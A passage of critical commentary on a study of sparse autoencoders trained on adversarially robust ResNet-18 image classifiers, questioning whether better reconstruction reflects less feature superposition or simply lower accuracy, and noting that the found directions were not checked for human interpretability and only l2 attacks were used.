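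They say they can't think of another reason for the better reconstruction, but the robust networks' lower accuracy is a plausible one. The networks come from the same public collection that Moayeri and colleagues used, where the standard ResNet-18 classifies 69.8% of ImageNet test images correctly and the one trained with the largest l2 budget only 45.6%. A network that distinguishes less in an image may have simpler activity, which would be easier to reconstruct regardless of how its features overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that evidence of this kind ranges from models with known features to indirect measurements in trained networks.

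Better reconstruction by an autoencoder doesn't mean that people can understand the directions it finds. Gorton and Lewis cite earlier work in which the neurons of robust networks corresponded more often to concepts people recognise, but they didn't ask anyone to name the directions their own autoencoders found. A direction that cleanly represented "hospital tag" would count as a success by their measure. Their adversarial training and robust networks also used only l2 attacks, so the experiments don't show whether l-infinity training has the same effect on learned features.
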